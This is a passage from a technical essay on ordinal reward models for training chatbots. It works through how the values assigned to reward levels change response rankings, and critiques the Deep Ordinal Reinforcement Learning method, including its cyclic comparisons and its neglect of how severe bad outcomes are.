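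Peng and colleagues write that ordinal regression does not assume uniform intervals between levels. This is true of their loss but not of their score, which adds exactly one point for every boundary. If v(k) is the value of level k, the general formula is

expected score = v(1) + Σ (v(k+1) − v(k)) × P(level > k), summed over k = 1, …, K − 1.

The model learns the probabilities, and the developer has to supply the values.

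Suppose response A is certain to be at level 3, while response B has an equal chance of being at level 2 or level 4. If levels 1 to 4 are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, both responses have an expected score of 3. Raising the value of level 4 to 10 raises B's expected score to 6. Keeping the original values for levels 3 and 4 but making levels 1 and 2 worth −1 and 0 lowers it to 2. All three sets of values respect the order of the levels. B is better exactly when the step from level 3 to level 4 is worth more than the step from level 2 to level 3, and no amount of data about the order can show which step is worth more.

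WildReward's two scales differ in this way. Suppose response A is certain to produce positive engagement, and response B is equally likely to produce an error correction or explicit satisfaction. On the paper's scale from 1 to 4, the two tie at 3. On the model card's scale from 1 to 5, A scores 4 and B scores 3.5. Leaving a number free for a neutral level can therefore change which response an agent learns to give.

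The order of the levels is enough to rank two responses when one is at least as likely as the other to exceed every boundary. Every term in the formula is then at least as large for that response, whatever the values are. A and B can't be ranked this way, because A is more likely to be above level 2 and B is more likely to be above level 3. A developer could check how often such conflicts occur among a chatbot's responses, and worry about the values only if the conflicts are common.

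The values assigned to the levels matter more in reinforcement learning, because training also trades off one prompt against another. If the values are evenly spaced, moving an answer from rejected to corrected adds as much reward as moving a user from engaged to fully satisfied. If the second improvement is easier to learn, the chatbot will neglect the first.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* suggests, as future work, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the expected score. If the levels are worth 1 to 4, any such penalty would favour A, since only B is uncertain. If level 4 is worth 10 instead and the penalty is λ times the variance, B scores 6 − 16λ, so A wins only if λ is above 0.19. Penalising risk may be sensible, but it requires choosing λ as well as the values of the levels.

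The developer could obtain the values by asking people to choose between A, a certain level 3, and B, a gamble between level 2 and level 4. If they would choose B only when the chance of level 4 is at least 80 per cent, then v(3) = 0.2 v(2) + 0.8 v(4). With level 2 at 0 and level 4 at 1, level 3 is worth 0.8. People may find such questions hard, but their answers give information about the gaps between levels, which ordinary ratings do not measure.

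### Learning from rewards without values

An agent can also learn without numeric values for the reward levels. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) is motivated partly by cases where adding rewards seems wrong. In medicine, for example, curing several patients should not compensate for one death.

They adapted Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action. Their version estimates how often each reward level will follow an action, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose an action brings level 3 now, and the agent expects one reward at level 2 and one at level 3 afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the counts for levels 1 to 3 are 0, 0.9 and 1.9. Dividing each count by their total gives probabilities of 0, 0.32 and 0.68.

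The method then compares actions by the probability of getting a better level, with ties counting as half:

P(a beats b) = Σ P(a gets level k) × [P(b gets a level below k) + ½ P(b gets level k)].

It averages this probability over all the alternatives and chooses the action with the highest average. The response at level 3 and the response at level 2 or 4 each beat the other with probability 0.5, so they tie whatever value each level has.

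Zap and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm. They replaced the usual numeric rewards with their ranks. The ordinal agents mostly did about as well as agents with the original rewards, and learned to balance the pole faster. On the arm task, a neural-network version succeeded in nearly all attempts after 1,000 episodes, compared with about 60 per cent for an ordinary agent with altered rewards. The ordinal agents took up to about two and a half times as much computing time.

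The experiment altered the rewards by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by 100. This changes their size and zero point but keeps the relative gaps between levels. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary agents can be sensitive to the scale of their rewards. It does not show what happens when a designer spaces the levels wrongly, which is the problem ordinal rewards are supposed to solve.

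The method doesn't account for how bad a bad outcome is. If one treatment always leads to level 3, and another leads to level 4 with probability 0.6 and level 1 with probability 0.4, the method ranks the second higher, even if level 1 means the patient dies. Zap and colleagues mention that an agent could avoid certain levels completely, but this needs a rule beyond the comparison. Converting counts into probabilities also discards their total, so ten rewards at level 3 count the same as one.

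The comparisons can also go round in a circle. Take three actions on a five-level scale:

| Action | Possible levels | Average chance of beating the other two |
|---|---|---|
| A | always 3 | 0.50 |
| B | 4 with probability 0.6, 1 with probability 0.4 | 0.48 |
| C | 5 with probability 0.4, 2 with probability 0.6 | 0.52 |

B beats A with probability 0.6, C beats B with probability 0.64, and A beats C with probability 0.6. The agent chooses C because it has the highest average probability of winning. If B becomes unavailable, the agent switches to A, although nothing about A or C has changed. An agent that compares expected scores would never switch this way, because each action's score is independent of the alternatives.

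A chatbot has too many possible responses to compare them all, but a developer could compare the eight that WildReward's training method samples for each prompt. OPRM's pairwise formula would need only one change for this, which is to count ties as half a win. The choice of best and worst responses would then not depend on the values assigned to the levels. But a response with a 51 per cent chance of being excellent and a 49 per cent chance of being dangerous would beat one that is reliably good.
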